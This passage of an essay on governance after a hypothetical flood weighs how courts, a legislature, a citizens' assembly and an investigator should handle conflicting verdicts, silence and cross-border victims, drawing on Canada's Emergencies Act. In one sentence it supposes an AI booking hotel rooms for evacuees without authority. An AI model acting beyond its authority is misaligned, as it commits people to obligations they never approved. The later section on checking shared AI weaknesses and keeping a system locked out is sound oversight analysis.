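Suppose a court finds that the flooding was unlawful, while the assembly finds that opening the gates was the right decision. Both verdicts can be right because they concern different questions. The legislature could then indemnify the people involved without pretending they had obeyed the law. It should not use the assembly's approval as a reason to reduce the residents' compensation.

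Real conflicts arise when several bodies answer the same question, and they are likely even among competent bodies. If four bodies each have an independent 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the chance that they all agree is

0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.41.

At least one body would disagree with the others about 59 percent of the time. A second opinion can catch errors, but the statute has to specify in advance which body's answer counts.

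In the flood case, the court should make the final decision on what the law required that night. The legislature should start from the investigator's findings, identify any it rejects, and explain why. If the legislature ratifies an act that the court has held unlawful, the ratification should change the act's legal status without removing anyone's claim.

New evidence can also show that an earlier verdict was wrong. If the investigator finds a valid signed order in the minister's safe, the court should hear the case again. An appeal might also reverse a ruling years later, as could still happen in Canada. Either way, residents should keep their compensation, since they would have spent it on new houses by then.

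### If nobody decides

Several bodies can each wait for another to act. In March 2022 Mosley refused to suspend Canada's emergency measures because the government had already revoked them (Red Deer Advocate's *Judge nixes doomed bid to halt emergency orders*). The next month the government asked the court to throw out the whole challenge, which a group of nurses had brought. In its brief, it pointed to the review committee and the inquiry that the Act already provided for (Attorney General of Canada's *AGC*, 2022). Mosley later dismissed the nurses' case for lack of standing, and ruled on the emergency declaration only because other challengers had it (Federal Court's *Canadian Frontline Nurses and Kristen Nagle v The Attorney General of Canada*, 2024).

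The committee would have been a poor substitute. The Act required it to report within seven sitting days after the emergency ended, but a Parliament of Canada transcript shows members still debating which witnesses to call after Mosley's ruling in 2024. Missing such a deadline therefore needs to have a consequence.

When a body does not vote, the rules can treat its silence as approval or as refusal, and Canada's Emergencies Act does some of each. The government must put a declaration before both houses within seven sitting days, but the houses have no deadline to vote. The powers continue while members debate, so silence at first works as approval. After about a month the declaration expires, so silence then works as refusal. But the cabinet can renew the declaration, and a renewal takes effect before Parliament votes on it.

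Treating silence as approval is convenient when an administrator's acts are usually sensible, because the legislature does not have to spend time on every road closure. But the government often controls the timetable, so it could ratify an unpopular act by never scheduling a vote. Treating silence as refusal, as German agency law does, seems the better rule for the flood, where the residents cannot force the legislature to meet.

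Treating silence as refusal also has a weakness, because opponents can win by delaying. Canada's Act offers a partial remedy by letting twenty members of the Commons, or ten senators, force their house to consider ending an emergency. The house must take up the question within three sitting days and vote after at most ten hours of debate. The flood statute could let a similar number of legislators, on either side, force a vote on ratification.

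Silence should not count as refusal for every act, though. If the AI had booked hotel rooms for evacuees without authority, that rule might leave the hotel owners unpaid. Promises to outsiders who acted in good faith should therefore stand unless the legislature promptly rejects them, and even then it should pay for what the outsiders have already provided.

Silence should also never count as forgiveness or condemnation. If no body has reached a verdict on a minister, the public record should state that.

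### If the judges use the same AI

Briefings for other bodies, as well as the legislature, could repeat the river system's mistakes. The investigator, the court's expert and the assembly's organisers might all use the same model, or different models with the same weakness.

The investigator could test for shared weaknesses by planting ten false entries in a practice copy of the storm records and asking each body's AI to find them. If two systems miss the same four entries, their agreement on the real records is weak evidence. At least one body should also have people read, without AI help, the separate file of records around the gate command.

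If a body discovers too late that it relied on the river system's model, it should check the affected facts by hand and reconsider any finding that depended on them. The AI should stay locked out until the body finishes, because a system should not regain its powers based on its own summary.

### When the valley is in another country

All of these bodies belong to one country, but the river could cross a border and the 400 homes could be in another. Their owners would then have no vote for the legislature and no chance of a place in the assembly. They might be able to sue in the city's courts, but in a foreign language. If they sued at home, the city's government could claim sovereign immunity, which defeated the Credit Suisse bondholders' suit in New York.

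The investigation is the easiest part to open to them. International rules on air crashes let a country whose citizens died appoint an expert to follow the investigation, visit the site and see the facts that investigators have approved for release. A flood inquiry could give the valley's government the same rights or more. Two countries that regularly share a river could set up a joint investigating body in advance, with equal numbers from each side. The gate controls should also alert the valley's emergency services first, whichever side of the border the valley is on.

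The city's legislature cannot settle the legal question for the other country. Under international law, a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaching an obligation to another state, so the valley's government could still bring a claim even if the legislature ratified the act. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility do allow a plea of necessity in narrow circumstances. The plea fails if the act seriously damaged an essential interest of the other state, and even if it succeeds, the state that acted may still owe compensation.

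However, usually only governments can bring such claims, and the valley's government might trade this one away for a better deal on fishing, so the residents need their own right to claim. Canada's Act offers compensation to "any person", not only to citizens, but a court might decide that it covers only losses inside Canada. The flood statute should explicitly cover people across the border, on the same terms and deadlines.

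The two countries would find it harder to share the judgement of blame. The assembly could draw half its members from people who live along other rivers in the valley's country, but the city's voters may not accept foreigners judging their minister. The two countries could instead hold separate assemblies, give them the same evidence and publish both verdicts. If only the assembly in the valley's country condemned the flood, the city's legislature would have to explain publicly why it disagreed.
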